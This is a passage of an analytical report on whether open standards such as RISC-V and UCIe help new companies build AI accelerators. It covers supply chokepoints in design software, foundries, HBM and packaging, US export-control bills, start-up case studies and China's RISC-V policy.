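Buyers have few ways to find and compare chiplets. OCP opened a marketplace in 2024 that lists chiplets, design tools and services, but a listing does not prove that two products work together. BTW Media looked for a universal list of certified UCIe products and an independent survey of packages that combine chiplets from different vendors, and found neither. Demand may be growing, since Arm reports that equipment makers have begun to ask suppliers about chiplets as well as complete chips. However, Arm sells processor designs for such chiplets, so it has an interest in making demand appear strong.

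An open market for accelerator parts therefore looks at least several years away. The first multi-vendor products will probably come from partners that plan a package together, and will use chiplets for narrow jobs such as networking. If suitable chiplets went on sale in late 2027 and a start-up then began designing a die to match them, the design would usually take 12 to 24 months. The start-up would finish it between late 2028 and late 2029, and would still have to get the die manufactured. A start-up that wants to sell an accelerator sooner has to design the surrounding chiplets itself or find a partner willing to share its plans.

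## Inputs that open standards leave closed

A start-up that uses RISC-V and UCIe depends on the same suppliers for its other inputs whether it designs all its chiplets itself or shares the work with a partner. The table lists the main suppliers and how close the best open or Chinese substitute had come to matching them by late 2026.

| Input | Main suppliers | Best substitute | How far behind it is |
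|---|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Chinese tools, open-source tools | Huawei and partners have key tools for 14 nm; fully open chips use 130 nm |
| Process design kits | Each foundry, for its own processes | Open kits | 55 nm at best |
| PHYs | A few sellers of design IP | Simpler digital links | 16 times slower in one research chip |
| Advanced foundry capacity | TSMC, with about 90% | SMIC | About two years by Huawei's account, and far smaller volumes |
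| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | ChangXin Memory | Almost no HBM sales |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Standard packages | A seventh of the UCIe bandwidth per mm of die edge |
| AI software | Nvidia | PyTorch, Triton, open compilers | Varies with the chip and the model |

### Design software

For almost six weeks in 2025, the United States restricted sales of EDA software to China through letters from BIS to the vendors. Siemens's letter was dated 23 May, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025). Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and a second on 2 July that lifted the restrictions immediately. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the ban looked more like a bargaining move in trade talks than a lasting policy, because it would have done disproportionate damage.

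A longer ban would have hurt because most customers now subscribe to their design software. A customer with an older perpetual licence could stop paying for updates and keep using the version it had, but Kundojjala and colleagues explain that a subscriber that stops paying loses access entirely. A ban on renewals could therefore stop a chip project halfway through.

The reversal let the vendors resume business with most Chinese customers, but it left in place the controls on certain chip-design software that BIS had added in December 2024 and the restrictions on companies on the Entity List.

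Chinese vendors have been slowly gaining market share. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS report by Reinsch and Junusova, describes a slow decline in the American share of the market. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, the three big vendors had about 80% of the Chinese market in 2023, down from 90% six years earlier. Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, had 6%.

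The same summary reports that Chinese tools cover about 70% of EDA categories but do not yet form a complete set. A designer needs tools for every step from code to finished layout, so a firm with 70% of them still needs foreign software to finish a chip. The gaps are worse for newer processes. Huawei and local vendors developed tools for 14-nanometre and older processes and finished validating them by 2023, according to a Chinese report cited by TrendForce. Leading foundries introduced the 14-nanometre generation more than a decade ago. TrendForce also reports that another company, UniVista, covers all of digital verification, the longest part of a chip project.

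Kleinhans (2022) judged that Chinese rivals to the most advanced EDA tools were highly unlikely to emerge within the decade, but that Chinese alternatives for particular steps or types of chip were highly likely to appear. Both forecasts have held up so far.

Open-source EDA tools have no vendor who could cut off access. Yosys turns code into standard circuits, OpenROAD places and connects them, and Verilator simulates the design. The ETH Zurich team behind Occamy uses some of these tools, but Scheffler and colleagues write that commercial software still clearly outperforms them. They also show that performance drops as a project becomes more open. Occamy, which has open logic but relied on Synopsys software, has 432 cores, while chips designed with open tools have at most a few processing elements. Basilisk, which also uses an open description of the factory's process, is a 130-nanometre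 design with one core. The team is now using open tools to lay out a cluster of Occamy-style cores at 22 nanometres.

### Process kits and PHYs

A process design kit, or PDK, is a foundry's description of one of its manufacturing processes. It specifies for the design software how the transistors behave, which layers the factory can print and which layout rules apply. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, foundries start developing these kits with the EDA vendors about 24 months before production. A new EDA vendor therefore needs the foundry's cooperation as well as good software.

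The designer of an open core can publish its code because the code describes logic and belongs to the designer. A PDK belongs to the foundry, and an advanced one contains details that competing foundries would want. Some foundries have published kits for older processes: GlobalFoundries for 180 nanometres, SkyWater and IHP for 130, and ICsprout for 55. Scheffler and colleagues need 12 nanometres or finer for their compute chiplets, and they point out that only the advanced foundries, not designers, can publish the kits for those processes.

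PHYs, the circuits that send and receive signals on a link, may be even harder to open. Software can translate a core's code into circuits for a new process, but a fast PHY has analogue parts that specialists must design for a particular process and set of tools. Publishing a layout for an advanced process would also reveal part of the foundry's confidential design kit, so the designer could hardly release it without the foundry's consent.

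Open projects often use slower, fully digital links instead. Occamy's main link between its two chiplets carries 8 GB/s and uses 1.6 picojoules per bit. One standard UCIe module at top speed would carry 128 GB/s in each direction, with a target of 0.75 picojoules per bit. Occamy's designers could accept the slower link because each chiplet has its own memory.

Occamy's designers had no way around the HBM interface, so they bought the controller and PHY from Rambus. They also used standard cells from Arm, which are small ready-made circuits that software assembles into the rest of a chip. Occamy therefore contains Arm's intellectual property, even though it needed no licence for Arm's instruction set.

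### Foundries and the machines they buy

Even Chinese RISC-V designers use TSMC, which reportedly makes Alibaba's C950 processor. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), BIS introduced its rule on foundry checks in January 2025 because Huawei had used a shell company to order possibly millions of chips from TSMC. In July 2026, four months before BIS's stricter version took effect, Warren argued that the rule had become ineffective because BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement behind it.

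Chinese foundries are the obvious alternative for a Chinese designer, but they also depend on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Netherlands bans the export to China of ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. Chinese plants can still print fine features with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

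FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) reports that leading Chinese producers such as Huawei say they are two years behind the market leaders. The gap in volume looks larger. China's biggest data centre using domestic chips reportedly had only 9,000 of them in April 2026, making it about 1% of the size of the largest American one. FDD, a Washington think tank, favours tighter controls, but its account is consistent with other analysts' estimates that Chinese output is low.

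The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced on 2 April 2026, would make it harder for Chinese foundries to catch up. The original bill would have banned exports of DUV machines to all of China, named five Chinese chip companies and given allies 150 days to adopt similar controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It had 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April.

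Its sponsors have since narrowed it. They dropped some restrictions after complaints from allies and American technology companies but kept the countrywide limit on ASML's immersion DUV machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered another version as an addition to the annual defence bill. Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would work like this:

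1. Within 90 days, US agencies would identify the "key chokepoint" machines and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. They would start negotiating with allies immediately.
2. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department would restrict all such machines of American origin. The agencies would also either certify that every allied supplier country had matched the controls or list those that had not. The Commerce Department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
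3. If any ally had not matched them, the department would extend American controls to that country's machines. Any controlled American content above 0% could bring a machine under them.
4. Companies would need a licence to service equipment in the listed plants, even equipment that those plants already own.

The last step could reduce China's current capacity, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. The countrywide limits would not apply to existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate.

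ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that a statute would make controls on chipmaking tools almost impossible to change, whereas an administration can now change them at will. This argument applies less to Baumgartner's amendment, which would expire after five years.

In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether the MATCH Act would pass. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would include it. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the act too broad and said Congress might not get to it until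 2027. The Dutch trade minister was about to visit Washington to argue against it.

The equipment makers have a lot of revenue at stake in China. China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, 39% of the main suppliers' revenue, according to a House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. ASML expected China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026.

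### Memory and packaging

Three companies supply nearly all HBM. JEDEC publishes the interface standard, so a new memory maker can find out what its product must do, but the company still has to make dense memory chips and stack them without ruining too many. ChangXin Memory is the Chinese company best placed to do this, but American export controls limit its access to equipment. FDD lists it among the companies that the original version of the MATCH Act would have restricted.

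An accelerator can use cheaper memory, but it then generates text much more slowly. To produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all of a typical model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. Nvidia's B200 has eight HBM stacks that together supply 8 TB/s, according to Scheffler and colleagues, so it could read the 70 GB about 114 times a second. A card with 0.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth could do so about seven times a second, however fast its matrix engine was. Serving many users at once narrows the gap, because the chip can use each parameter for all of them after reading it once.

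Advanced packaging does not need the newest lithography. Occamy's silicon base, for example, is made on a 65-nanometre process. Packaging does need precise assembly equipment and enough experience to join several expensive dies and memory stacks without wasting many of them. China has large packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, so it starts from a better position in packaging than in EUV lithography. The American controls on packaging equipment are meant to slow China down.

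A start-up outside China can legally buy HBM and CoWoS packaging, but it has to wait behind the four largest customers. If it wants HBM, it can't avoid the wait by choosing a standard package, because today's HBM needs the finer wiring of an advanced package.

### Software

A company can write its own AI software without a foreign supplier's approval, and much of what it needs is already open, including PyTorch, Triton and LLVM. Published code would be about as hard for a government to withhold as the RISC-V specification.

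Nvidia's advantage comes from the enormous amount of tested code that runs on CUDA and from customers' experience debugging it. A rival must match enough of that code for a customer to move a model to its chips without months of trouble.

Moving the kernels may be the cheaper part. If a customer had 200 Triton kernels and about 70% of them ran unchanged, as in Meta's test, about 60 would need changes. At two weeks each, the changes would take one engineer about two and a half years and cost about $600,000 at $250,000 a year. This estimate is optimistic because code written directly in CUDA would need more work than Triton code.

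Lost speed can cost more. If the moved model runs at only 70% of the speed that well-tuned software would give, the customer needs 43% more chips for the same work, which adds $4.3 million to a $10 million purchase. To offset that, the start-up would have to cut its price by 30% or spend the money on compiler engineers.

### What a first chip costs

An instruction-set licence would account for little of this, as the rough budget below shows. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a set of masks, the patterned plates a foundry uses to print a chip's layers, costs about $40 million for a leading-edge process. They also estimate that chip companies without factories spend $80,000–150,000 a year per engineer on design tools, design IP and verification. The budget uses the middle of that range. The size of the team, its pay and the cost of the first batch are assumptions.

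| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 200 people × 2 years × $250,000 | $100 million |
| EDA, design IP and verification | 200 people × 2 years × $115,000 | $46 million |
| Masks | One set | $40 million |
| First wafers, packages and tests | One small batch | $4 million |
| Total | | $190 million |

The total is plausible, given that Kundojjala and colleagues put design costs for established companies at over $100 million for Nvidia and $170–260 million for Apple. The total excludes most of the AI software and the data-centre equipment around the chip.

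Arm's prices are confidential, so the licence fee is also an assumption. An upfront fee of $1 million, added to the $190 million, would make up 0.5% of the new total. A fee of $5 million would make up 2.6%, and one of $20 million 9.5%. The lower fees seem more realistic for an accelerator that only needs small control cores. The highest might be realistic for a company that wanted to design its own fast server processor, where the licence matters more anyway.

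A mistake that forced the start-up to remake the chip would cost 10 to 20 times as much as the $5 million licence. A start-up with limited money would do better to spend it on verification than to choose an instruction set by price.

### Orders that companies could not fill

Chinese RISC-V companies don't have to buy a licence for the instruction set, but some cannot fill all their orders. At an industry summit in Shenzhen in October 2026, Ji found that some exhibitors had orders for 60,000 units but had delivered only 20,000 to 30,000. Ji calls production capacity the industry's most urgent constraint and explains that foundries worldwide favour their largest customers and serve small design companies last.

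The Chinese word for the units, *pian* (片), can mean either chips or wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 mm², so 60,000 wafers would hold more than eight million large processors. That volume is hard to believe for small companies selling server chips, though not for makers of tiny controllers. If the orders were for 60,000 large chips, they would need about 430 wafers, plus extra for defects.

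On that reading, the companies were asking for little capacity. TSMC's CoWoS lines alone could handle more than 65,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A foundry could fit in a few hundred more, so the companies' low priority would explain the delay better than a worldwide shortage of machines. A start-up in California could be in the same position even if no export controls applied to it.

Ji does not name the companies or their foundries, and failed tests or a shortage of memory may have caused some of the delays. Companies also have a reason to blame their suppliers. Still, manufacturing was the binding limit for these companies. They had a free instruction set, finished designs and willing buyers, but half or more of the ordered units had not arrived.

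### If production becomes Chinese too

The limit could move, because Chinese suppliers improve as export controls send them customers. The Wire China reported that even the brief EDA ban of 2025 benefited Chinese software developers. China's share of Synopsys's revenue fell from 16% to 12% in the company's 2025 financial year, although part of the drop may be because Synopsys bought the simulation company Ansys, which increased its total revenue. ASML warns in 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) that a ban would likewise speed up the development of Chinese lithography machines. ASML has an interest in making this argument because it would lose sales under the MATCH Act, but the EDA market gives the warning some support.

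If Chinese plants learned to make advanced chips and HBM in large numbers with Chinese equipment, the United States could no longer stop a Chinese accelerator at the foundry. Its remaining options would include restricting design software and instruction-set licences. Being refused a licence could still hurt a Chinese company that had built its processors on Arm, but not one that had spent ten years on RISC-V. RISC-V is therefore worth more to China as insurance than its small share of today's costs suggests.

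Baumgartner's amendment would require US agencies to work out how to tell whether China or another "country of concern" makes comparable equipment in high volume, and to repeat their review every year. A machine that Chinese companies could buy at home would no longer give Washington much leverage.

People disagree mainly about how soon that might happen. Supporters of the MATCH Act think tighter controls can keep China dependent for years, while ASML expects them to end that dependence sooner. For design tools, Reinsch and Junusova consider shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement bigger threats to American economic security than Chinese substitutes. An association of EDA companies helped pay for their report. This makes their conclusion more credible, because the association's members would benefit from an argument that controls drive customers away.

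Chinese production would do less for the independence of companies elsewhere. A European start-up that moved from TSMC to SMIC would then depend on Beijing's export policy and might still need American design software. It would be more independent only if it could switch between the two foundries, which would require redesigning the PHYs for the other foundry's process kit and paying for another set of masks.

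## How new accelerator companies have fared

If open standards let many firms build competitive accelerators, some of those firms should have customers by now. The table covers eight companies outside China that used RISC-V or UCIe to design AI chips, or processors meant to work with them.

| Company | Founded | Main products | Open standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenstorrent | 2016 | Blackhole accelerators (6 nm), Galaxy servers, licensed designs | RISC-V | Independent |
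| SiFive | 2015 | Cores for other companies' chips | RISC-V | Independent |
| Axelera | 2021 | Metis chips (12 nm) for cameras, robots and factories | RISC-V | Independent |
| Rebellions | 2020 | Atom (5 nm) and Rebel-Quad (4 nm) | UCIe | Independent, with state backing |
| d-Matrix | 2019 | Corsair (6 nm); Raptor, due in late 2027 | UCIe, for Raptor's link to Nvidia | Independent; Nvidia plans to invest |
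| Ventana | 2018 | Server cores | RISC-V | Part of Qualcomm |
| Rivos | 2021 | Server processor with a built-in accelerator, in development | RISC-V | Part of Meta |
| Esperanto | 2014 | Accelerator with over 1,000 small cores (7 nm) | RISC-V | Closed its chip business in 2025 |

Five of the eight remain independent, larger firms bought two, and one closed. The failure rate among all new accelerator companies is probably higher, because those that fail early rarely become well known.

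### Tenstorrent raised money instead of selling

Tenstorrent comes closest to what enthusiasts for open standards hoped for. In October 2026 it raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion, up from $2.6 billion in 2024, according to *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks* (Dina, 2026). Earlier in the year it had discussed a takeover with companies including Intel and Qualcomm, but its chief executive, Jim Keller, said it chose to raise money instead. He described as a turning point a demonstration in May in which the company's Galaxy servers ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

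Tenstorrent sells hardware, from single cards to racks of servers, and licenses its designs to companies that build their own chips, including Samsung and LG. Licensing spreads design ability directly, though it leaves licensees dependent on Tenstorrent, much as they would be on Arm for a finished core. They could get a RISC-V core from another supplier, but the matrix engine belongs to Tenstorrent.

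Tenstorrent (2026) says the new money is for volume manufacturing and commercial expansion. Move the Needle's *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia's AI computing* (2026) explains that a hardware company has to finance production, secure components, test complete systems and support them around the world. A free instruction set does not lower the cost of any of these.

Tenstorrent's new $1.5 billion in funding is about eight times the $190 million estimated earlier for a first chip. At the $250,000 per employee assumed in that estimate, its 1,150 employees would cost about $290 million a year, so pay alone could use up the new money in about five years if the company had no revenue. One of the investors is Cadence Ventures, which belongs to one of the three big EDA vendors.

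Keller also said that Tenstorrent can compete on price and accept orders that may be too small for bigger rivals. This is a sensible way for a newcomer to find customers, but it also suggests that the largest orders still go to other companies.

### Rebellions had a government behind it

Rebellions is the best example of a young company using UCIe in a large accelerator. It also had help that few start-ups could get. Its chief executive, Sunghyun Park, describes the Korean government's policy as "We need one champion", and Gordon (2026), in *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government, Rebellions CEO Sunghyun*, reports how that worked in practice:

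- The Korea National Growth Fund co-led a $400 million funding round in March 2026.
- Samsung manufactures the chips and SK hynix supports the company with memory. Both are investors.
- By Park's account, the government asked SK Telecom and KT, two large data-centre operators, to become customers.

Rebellions had the two largest HBM suppliers among its shareholders. It also avoided the queue for TSMC's CoWoS packaging, because Samsung packages its Rebel-Quad chip. UCIe probably mattered less than either advantage, because Rebellions designed all four compute dies itself and could have connected them with a proprietary link.

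Rebellions has raised about $850 million in total, and its latest valuation was around $2.3 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions*. Arm is among its investors. Rebellions' Atom chips entered mass production in 2023, and customers in Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States have deployed them.

Those sales were probably small at first. Park said in July 2026, three years after mass production started, that the company had begun to earn real revenue, according to TMTPost's *三星电子支持的韩国AI芯片创企Rebellions计划明年在韩IPO*. Wang (2026) reported that month in *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* that Rebel-Quad was due to start shipping in the second half of 2026. Rebellions also plans to list its shares in Korea in the first half of 2027, according to Wang (2026) in *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference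 chips*. A listing would require it to publish regular accounts, making it easier to tell how much it sells to customers other than those its government encouraged.

Gordon describes Rebellions as the face of South Korea's push for AI chips that don't depend on Nvidia or any other American or Chinese company. In November 2026, however, Rebellions agreed to use Nvidia's proprietary NVLink Fusion for its next chip, the R200. According to NVIDIA, Rebellions also plans to build on Nvidia's rack design, and SK Telecom plans to deploy the result. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) reports that the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so the companies may still change their plans. The R200's specifications were undisclosed at the time, according to de Looper's *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU*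 (2026).

Korea would gain an accelerator that a Korean company designed and a Korean foundry made. But if Nvidia later refused to supply the links or switches, SK Telecom could not expand the system without redesigning it. Rebellions chose to rely on Nvidia for the network even though it had the backing of a government, two memory makers and two telecoms companies.

### Nvidia buys into its challengers

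d-Matrix made a similar choice. It joined NVLink Fusion in September 2026 on undisclosed financial terms, according to ServerNews' *d-Matrix присоединилась к альянсу NVLink Fusion, чтобы интегрировать свои ИИ-ускорители*. The following month, The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership* reported that Nvidia planned to take a stake in it. The new funding round would value d-Matrix at close to $5 billion, up from $2 billion in November 2025, by the account in Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia Is Funding the Chip Startup Built to Beat It* (2026).

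According to the same account, d-Matrix will first ship Raptor, its next chip, in the fourth quarter of 2027. The company's valuation would therefore more than double about a year before customers could use the chip that valuation depends on. d-Matrix already has a product, Corsair, and some customers, including the cloud company Parasail, which plans to run d-Matrix accelerators alongside Nvidia's hardware.

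Dina describes a series of deals over the previous year in which Nvidia paid to license a rival's technology and hired some of its staff without buying the company. The first was a $20 billion licence from Groq, which designs AI chips. In August, Nvidia held talks with Rebellions about a technical partnership, an investment and possibly an acquisition.

SiFive also plans to support NVLink Fusion, so three of the five companies that remain independent intend to connect their products to Nvidia's network. Unlike the other two, SiFive sells processor cores and does not compete with Nvidia's GPUs. It presents RISC-V as the control layer for other companies' accelerators, according to Jon Peddie Research's *SiFive makes the case for RISC-V as the control layer for custom* (2026). Lilly reports that SiFive's BigSky server has 32 cores, and Li's *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers with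 CUDA, Nvidia links* (2026) lists support for Nvidia's CUDA software among the server's features. SiFive benefits if many companies design accelerators, or if Nvidia keeps most of the market and its customers want a new kind of host processor.

### A market that needs no HBM

Axelera's chips run trained models in cameras, robots and industrial machines, and they use RISC-V cores for control. More than 600 customers were deploying its products by September 2026, according to IO+'s *Axelera AI targets IPO within three to five years* (2026). The company has raised more than $450 million in equity, grants and debt since 2021, and hopes to list its shares in North America within three to five years.

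A camera chip can be small, use an older process and do without HBM or advanced packaging, so Axelera avoids most of the production chokepoints that hold back a data-centre start-up. Its customer count is good evidence that a new European company can sell AI chips, but weak evidence about accelerators for large models. However, Axelera's newer Europa chip is meant for more demanding work, and Dell and Supermicro sell systems with it.

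Some data-centre start-ups are also trying to do without HBM. Tenstorrent's Blackhole cards use the cheaper memory found in ordinary graphics cards. Raptor stacks memory directly beneath the processor (Knight, 2026, *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*). Positron, another American start-up, uses consumer-grade memory and has raised $875 million (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*). These companies give technical reasons for their designs, but a start-up that cannot get enough HBM also has a commercial reason to use other memory.

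### Where the engineers went

The Ventana and Rivos teams, which could design fast RISC-V processors, now work for Qualcomm and Meta respectively. Both buyers could easily have paid for an Arm licence, and Qualcomm already had one.

An open instruction set makes this kind of takeover easier. After Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a designer of Arm cores, in 2021, Arm sued, arguing that Nuvia's licence could not pass to a new owner without Arm's consent. During the dispute, Arm also gave notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's own architecture licence, but later withdrew the notice. A jury largely sided with Qualcomm in December 2024, but by then its new processors had been under legal threat for more than two years. Qualcomm avoided this risk with Ventana's RISC-V cores because it needed nobody's consent to keep using the instruction set.

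The freedom that helps engineers start a company also makes the company more attractive to a large buyer. Large chip or internet companies have tried to acquire or invest in at least five of the eight (Ventana, Rivos, Tenstorrent, Rebellions and d-Matrix), counting takeover talks and planned investments.

The Rivos team can still use its design skills at Meta, whose in-house accelerators already use RISC-V cores. The team may help make those accelerators a stronger alternative to Nvidia's, which would reduce Nvidia's power over Meta. But small companies still couldn't buy Meta's accelerators, because Meta designs them for its own data centres.

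Esperanto could not find enough customers for its accelerator chip and wound down its chip business. A start-up called Ainekko then bought the designs and began to publish them as open source, so anyone can now study or reuse an accelerator that took years to develop.

### How small the newcomers are

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest users of CoWoS capacity and HBM left less than 10% of either in 2025 for everyone else, including Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese chipmakers and every start-up. These shares are a rough guide to how the market divides. Two of the four, Google and Amazon, are cloud companies that design chips largely for their own data centres. The new companies' main competition therefore comes partly from customers that have stopped buying other companies' chips for some of their work.

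These shares leave out accelerators that don't use HBM, such as Tenstorrent's, so they slightly understate the newcomers' position. They also measure inputs rather than computing power or sales. But the newcomers would need to sell a huge number of cards without HBM for their share to be much larger.

Investors seem to expect the newcomers to stay small for some time. Tenstorrent, Rebellions and d-Matrix would together be worth about $13.5 billion at their latest valuations, including one that d-Matrix was still discussing. Nvidia was worth about $5.2 trillion in August 2026, almost 400 times as much. Its investments in other companies alone were worth more than $63 billion, over four times as much as the three start-ups.

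### Against Nvidia on paper

The next table compares two of the newcomers' accelerators with Nvidia's B200, which is no longer Nvidia's newest. The speeds are theoretical peaks for 8-bit numbers.

| | Tenstorrent Blackhole | Rebellions Rebel-Quad | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 664 teraflops | 2,000 teraflops | 4,500 teraflops |
| Rated power | 300 watts | 600 watts | 1,000 watts |
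| Peak speed per watt | 2.2 teraflops | 3.3 teraflops | 4.5 teraflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.5 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per watt | 1.7 GB/s | 8 GB/s | 8 GB/s |

Rebel-Quad can do about a quarter less arithmetic per watt than the B200 but has the same memory bandwidth per watt. It could therefore be about as efficient as the B200 at generating text for a few users at a time. The B200 should be more efficient at processing long documents or serving many users at once, because arithmetic matters more for those tasks. Blackhole trails the B200 on both measures and would have to compete mainly on price.

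Rebellions' result is impressive for a company founded in 2020. But among Nvidia's chips, Rebel-Quad is closest in speed to the H200, which went on sale in 2024, about two years before Rebel-Quad was due to ship. A newcomer two years behind has to charge less, and it has fewer sales over which to spread its design costs.

Specifications also leave out software, which determines how much of a chip's peak performance a customer gets. A shared benchmark such as MLPerf is a better test because every participating company runs the same models under the same rules. Companies' own claims are much harder to compare. For example, d-Matrix (2026) announced that Parasail would combine d-Matrix accelerators with Nvidia's infrastructure to generate tokens ten times faster. Even if the system achieves that, the speedup would depend on both companies' hardware, so it could not show that d-Matrix's chips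 outperform Nvidia's.

### More time, or the wrong obstacle

Supporters of open standards can reasonably argue that it is too early to judge them, though this argument is stronger for UCIe than for RISC-V. Rebellions showed one of the first accelerators with UCIe's advanced-package link only in February 2026, almost four years after the first specification, and hardly any independent chiplets are on sale. UCIe is mainly supposed to lower design costs for start-ups, which can't be tested until they can buy the other dies they need.

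RISC-V has had more time than open chiplet standards to help new accelerator companies. Esperanto started in 2014 and Tenstorrent in 2016, and the vector extension has been stable since 2021. The unfinished matrix extensions may still help, mainly by letting the same software run on different companies' chips. But Tenstorrent designed its own matrix instructions, and Meta built hundreds of thousands of chips, without waiting for those extensions.

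The other explanation is that licences never kept new companies out. Groq, which was founded in the same year as Tenstorrent, designed its own instruction set and later signed a $20 billion licensing deal, worth more than Tenstorrent, Rebellions and d-Matrix combined. Investors have also backed many other challengers. The Korean company FuriosaAI, for example, raised $620 million in its fourth main funding round, according to Design & Reuse's *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D to Meet Surging Enterprise AI Inference*. Because so much money is going into AI chips generally, Tenstorrent's higher valuation is weak evidence of RISC-V's value.

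This explanation also fits what the companies say they need, which an open instruction set does not supply. Park says that AI takes "huge capital and huge talent", Tenstorrent is raising money for manufacturing, and Rebellions and d-Matrix are turning to Nvidia for a network.

For accelerators, the second explanation fits the record better. Licences matter more for the host processor, as Arm's dispute with Qualcomm showed, and SiFive's customers may benefit there first. RISC-V probably also made it cheaper to start Tenstorrent and Axelera, because they did not have to design control cores and compilers from scratch. But of the five independent companies, only Tenstorrent sells data-centre accelerators without a government sponsor or a planned link to Nvidia's network.

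This could still change for UCIe in a few more years. The clearest sign would be a start-up that designed only a compute die, bought the surrounding chiplets from other companies and sold the finished accelerator at a profit. Such an accelerator is very unlikely to reach customers before 2029.

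## RISC-V in China

Chinese companies have the same reasons as others to choose RISC-V, such as saving money and design work. They also know that a foreign government can cut them off from the alternatives.

Before Arm refused to license its fastest server cores to Alibaba, another Chinese company, Hygon, had been limited to an older AMD processor design. In 2016 AMD licensed its Zen design to joint ventures with Hygon, which sold x86 server chips based on it. The US government put Hygon on the Entity List in June 2019, and AMD never licensed a later generation to it, though Hygon could go on improving the old design.

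A firm that uses RISC-V keeps the right to design its next processor. Pan and Goh reported in *China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide, sources say* (Reuters, March 2025) that Chinese state bodies and research institutes see RISC-V as geopolitically neutral, while chip designers like its lower costs.

The government's wider aim is to reduce the effect of sanctions. CSET, which translated the Chinese government's *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information*, summarises one of the plan's goals as building domestic supply chains that export controls cannot disrupt. The plan calls for replacing imports faster in semiconductors, industrial control systems and satellite navigation.

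### From draft guidance to the five-year plan

Until 2025, RISC-V spread in China without an explicit national policy. Pan and Goh reported that eight government bodies, including the industry ministry and the internet regulator, were drafting the first national guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V. Their two unnamed sources thought the guidance might be published that month. Shares in several Chinese chip designers jumped, and VeriSilicon's rose by the 10% daily limit.

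It is unclear whether the eight bodies ever issued the guidance, but RISC-V entered national policy the following year through the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. At an industry conference in Wuhan on 10 April 2026, Vice Minister Xiong Jijun named faster deployment of RISC-V among the priorities for 2026–30, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities* (2026). The ministry also announced a plan to let AI chips from different Chinese makers work together in one computing cluster. The plan may matter more to AI chipmakers than the support for RISC-V, because a small company could then sell into clusters that already contain a larger rival's chips.

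On 15 September the ministry and China's main planning agency published the "15th five-year" plan for electronics manufacturing. Securities Times reports that one of its 17 main tasks, coordinating hardware and software, includes RISC-V research and commercialisation. The same task covers a complete set of AI hardware and software, as well as Chinese operating systems such as OpenHarmony. The plan also calls for work on every stage of chipmaking, for advanced packaging, and for AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

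RISC-V is a small part of the plan, whose headline targets for 2030 cover the whole electronics industry: 30 trillion yuan of annual revenue, with 3.5% of it spent on research. The planners evidently do not expect an open instruction set to make up for a lack of factories.

Gu Zhengshu, an analyst quoted in Securities Times, says RISC-V's main attraction for AI is the freedom to add matrix and vector instructions for particular models, which might get around traditional licensing limits. Gu adds that Chinese design software would have to support these instructions and automatically generate compilers for them. But accelerator makers could already create their own instructions without RISC-V, and private extensions have also fragmented RISC-V's software.

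China also has a lot of influence over the standard. Chinese companies and institutions, including Alibaba, Huawei, ZTE and Tencent, made up half of RISC-V International's 23 premier members, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Science and Technology Daily reports that Ao Li, vice president of a research academy under the industry ministry, urged Chinese companies and experts to participate more in international standards bodies and turn Chinese technical proposals into international standards.

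### Six billion chips and a disputed quarter

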